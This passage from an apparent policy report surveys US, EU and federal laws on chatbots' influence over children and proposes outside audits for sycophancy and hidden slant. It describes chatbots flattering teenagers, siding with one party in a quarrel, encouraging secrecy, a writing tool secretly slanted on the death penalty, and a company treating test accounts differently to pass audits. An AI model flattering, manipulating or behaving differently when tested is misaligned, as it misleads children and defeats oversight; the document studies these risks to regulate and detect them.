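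In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective and recommends parental controls instead. OpenAI introduced such controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and turn off the chatbot's memory. They may get an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress, but they normally can't read the chats.

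These controls mostly limit how much a teenager uses a chatbot. They don't change what it tells her, and a ten-minute chat about a quarrel fits within almost any time limit. Turning off memory is more relevant, because the chatbot can't build on what she told it last night. But it also has no record that this is the fifth friend she has accused. In the British trial of personal advice, people were only slightly more likely to follow the chatbot's advice when it had their personal details, so turning off memory may not make much difference either.

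How well parental controls work also depends on the parents, and some children have good reason to hide their chats from theirs. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objects to a federal bill because families differ. Alerting parents only in emergencies would respect more of these differences than giving them transcripts.

### From disclosure to flattery in American law

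The first American laws on companion chatbots dealt mainly with disclosure and suicide. New York's 2025 law requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and also makes operators take "reasonable measures" to keep sexually explicit images from users they know are minors. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. A chatbot could comply with both laws and still persuade the girl that her friend had betrayed her.

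California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), it would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom worried that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

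In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that even OpenAI supported it. The law replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors, and most of its requirements begin in July 2027. The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) requires companies to turn off chatbots' long-term memory and push notifications for minors by default, with some exceptions on memory for those aged 16 and over. It also limits minors by default to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

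The same law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of her, or discouraging her from telling an adult about a danger. It also covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which comes closer to regulating influence on opinions. But telling the girl that a good friend would have kept her secret involves no praise, so it would probably be legal. Companies must also assess risks to children. The harms they must consider include severe psychological harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy, but not a mistaken belief about a friend.

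If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm in a child's chatbot conversation, the law lets it notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It shouldn't notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger, and if it does notify the parent, it has to tell the child. This is more flexible than the duty to alert parents that Lecher describes.

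### New York's ban on AI opinions

A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 goes further. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it prohibits a dozen features in chats with under-18s, including flattery, suggestions that the chatbot has a relationship with the child, and encouragement of secrecy. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) also bans replies that a chatbot frames as its "personal opinions or emotional appeals". The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

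Whether a reply breaks the ban on personal opinions depends heavily on its wording. A chatbot couldn't reply "I think your friend was wrong", but "Good friends keep secrets" might be allowed, and the girl could take it as the same verdict. The impersonal reply might even persuade her more, because advice had a stronger effect on people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues when they saw it as objective. The ban would also let a chatbot tell a bully that mocking a classmate is wrong, as long as it didn't present this as its own view.

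New York's ban on sycophancy could do more, but the law doesn't define the word. It could cover taking the girl's side after hearing only her account, which is one of the main influences in support chats, or only obvious grovelling, which would leave most of that influence legal. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by Levy, warns that such vague terms make it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. The trade association CCIA argued in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026) that vague terms would discourage companies from offering young people useful AI, and that the law should cover only children under 13.

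A chatbot under this law also can't draw on personal matters that a minor mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before, so it couldn't ask the girl about the quarrel the next evening unless she brought it up again. It can ask about her emotions only in direct response to something she wrote. A question about what her friend might say would probably be allowed, since it isn't about the girl's own feelings.

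Companies must apply these bans to every user in New York unless they have checked that the user is an adult. They can accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer a way to check age without government identification and must delete the age data afterwards. These requirements reduce the damage from a breach like Discord's, provided companies and their contractors do delete the data.

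### Therapy laws and federal action

An Illinois law signed in August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also bars those professionals from letting AI make treatment decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Nevada bans companies from claiming that an AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts how companies use people's data and advertise to them.

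These laws mainly cover products sold as treatment, so they mostly don't apply to the girl's conversation about a quarrel if it takes place on a general-purpose chatbot. The Illinois law could therefore restrict a product like Therabot, which reduced adults' symptoms in a trial, more than it restricts a chatbot that nobody has tested for emotional support.

The federal GUARD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would restrict access the most. It would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification, and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. It would stop companion chatbots from shaping children's opinions only by keeping children away from them. Another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, aims partly to prevent emotional dependence, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children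 from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

Neither bill has become law. In June 2026 the House passed its own package on children's online safety, which PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes as a compromise. A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

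In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies. It asked the companies how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry gathers information and sets no rules, but the FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promised that its chatbot or writing assistant was neutral and then secretly slanted it, the FTC could argue that the promise had deceived customers.

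### What the EU counts as manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, addresses manipulation more directly. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if the aim or effect is to distort the person's behaviour and significant harm is likely. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

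The phrase "or the effect" means a regulator doesn't always have to prove someone planned the distortion. The European Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, for instance from human feedback. A chatbot that learned to flatter teenagers because users rewarded flattery could therefore fall under the ban.

The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the influence in the experiments. A girl who thinks slightly less of a friend probably hasn't suffered significant harm, and an opinion isn't a decision. The case would be much stronger if a chatbot exploited a thirteen-year-old's loneliness until she cut off her family and stopped eating. These bans are better suited to stopping serious abuse than to preventing small shifts that accumulate over a year.

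### Whether any law covers the essay tool

California's definition of a companion chatbot probably excludes the boy's writing assistant. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the definition covers only systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. ChatGPT might qualify even when he uses it for an essay, but a program that only suggests the next sentence probably would not.

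New York's new law covers any generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier draft with the same definition, saying it would cover every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. The law exempts tools that a company provides solely for efficiency, research or technical help, if they can't respond on topics outside that purpose. It is unclear whether an assistant that helps with essays on any topic would qualify for this exemption.

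Even if the law covers the assistant, it probably permits the suggestion that capital punishment is wrong because courts sometimes execute innocent people. The suggestion isn't flattery, and the assistant presents it as the next words of the boy's essay, not its own opinion. The EU's bans apply to writing tools as well as chatbots, but a slanted homework suggestion would rarely cause significant harm. A campaign group that secretly slanted the tool might break consumer law by lying about it, but none of these chatbot laws clearly forbids the slant itself.

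McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have pushed for legal definitions that would exempt some of their main products. A law that covers only companion chatbots misses much of the influence on people's opinions, but extending it to everything with a text box would burden harmless tools. A narrower rule could require the makers of school writing tools to disclose any instruction to favour one side.

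### How an outsider could test for slant

Someone has to check whether companies comply with a law against flattery or hidden slant. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 243 during negotiations, according to Built In, but SB 1119 brings audits back. A company whose chatbot is already available must have its first audit by January 2029, then one every two years. The auditors will mainly check whether the company follows the law's child-safety rules, so they could finish an audit without measuring how often the chatbot takes one side of a quarrel. The public will see only a high-level summary.

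Outside researchers could measure how often a chatbot endorses both people in a quarrel. They could write 200 quarrels between teenagers, tell each one from both sides, as the ELEPHANT benchmark does, and enter each version in a new teenage account on the app teenagers use. If the chatbot endorsed both people in 60 of the 200 quarrels, the rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about six points. Sometimes both people have a fair complaint, so trained counsellors should answer the same messages for comparison. The researchers should also challenge the chatbot's first reply and repeat some quarrels in accounts that already contain weeks of complaints, because a single polite question may not reveal how a chatbot behaves over long use.

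Neugnot-Cerioli suggests rating how strongly a chatbot shows particular behaviours, such as claiming emotions or trying to keep the conversation going. A parent could then learn that a chatbot rarely pretends to be human but often agrees with whatever a child tells it, a difference that a single safety score would not show.

To test an essay tool, researchers could write 40 neutral openings on the death penalty and collect ten suggestions for each. Suppose 260 of the 400 suggestions, or 65%, were against the death penalty. The usual margin of error would be about five points, but the uncertainty would be larger because suggestions for the same opening are likely to resemble one another. Writing more openings would reduce it more than collecting more suggestions for each.

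The researchers should then try openings that take a side. If the tool developed 95% of arguments against the death penalty but only 70% of arguments for it, it would be giving writers who support the death penalty less help, even if it seemed balanced after neutral openings. The researchers could also check which of the main arguments in a nonpartisan guide never appeared. That would show whether the tool tends to leave out victims' families, as it did for the boy.

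These percentages alone don't show what a fair tool would do, because opposing arguments don't deserve equal space on every subject. But researchers can notice a sudden change without deciding what would be fair. If the share of suggestions against the death penalty rose from 55% to 80% after an update, the maker would need to explain why. Regular tests on many subjects would also be more likely to catch a hidden instruction that applies to only one of them.

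A company could recognise the test accounts and treat them differently, as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests. To check for this, researchers could compare the test results with real conversations donated by consenting users, with other people's names removed. Researchers may also need legal protection, since some companies' terms forbid automated testing, and an adult who poses as a fifteen-year-old may also breach a company's terms.

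### Safeguards each side could accept

People who want AI to stay neutral and people who want it to teach values could both accept a chatbot that asks the girl what her friend might say. The question helps her reach her own verdict and gives her practice in fairness. They could also accept writing tools that wait for a first draft before helping, at least in schools, where a teacher can decide when an exercise calls for help. Both have reason to want published audits, since a neutral chatbot can drift from neutrality and a chatbot that teaches values can teach the wrong ones.

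Supporters of neutrality and supporters of guidance would disagree about New York's ban on chatbots giving personal opinions. Supporters of neutrality might welcome it as a limit on a company's influence over children. Supporters of guidance could object that a child who asks whether cruelty is wrong deserves a direct answer, though they might accept the rule if the chatbot could still give that answer without presenting it as its own opinion.

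Those who think teenagers shouldn't confide in AI at all would probably see most of these measures as second best. But as long as teenagers keep using chatbots, these critics could still support emergency help, limits on notifications and a ban on encouraging secrecy. Clinicians who see a role for AI could accept those measures too, but might want an exception to the memory limits for supervised treatment, where it helps if the chatbot remembers last week's session.

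Age checks are harder to agree on, because each way of keeping children out requires something of adults. California allows a company to skip them if it gives all its users the protections meant for children. An adult who wanted more than two hours a day would then have to prove their age, but most adults wouldn't need to. A fifteen-year-old who lied about her birthday would still get those protections.
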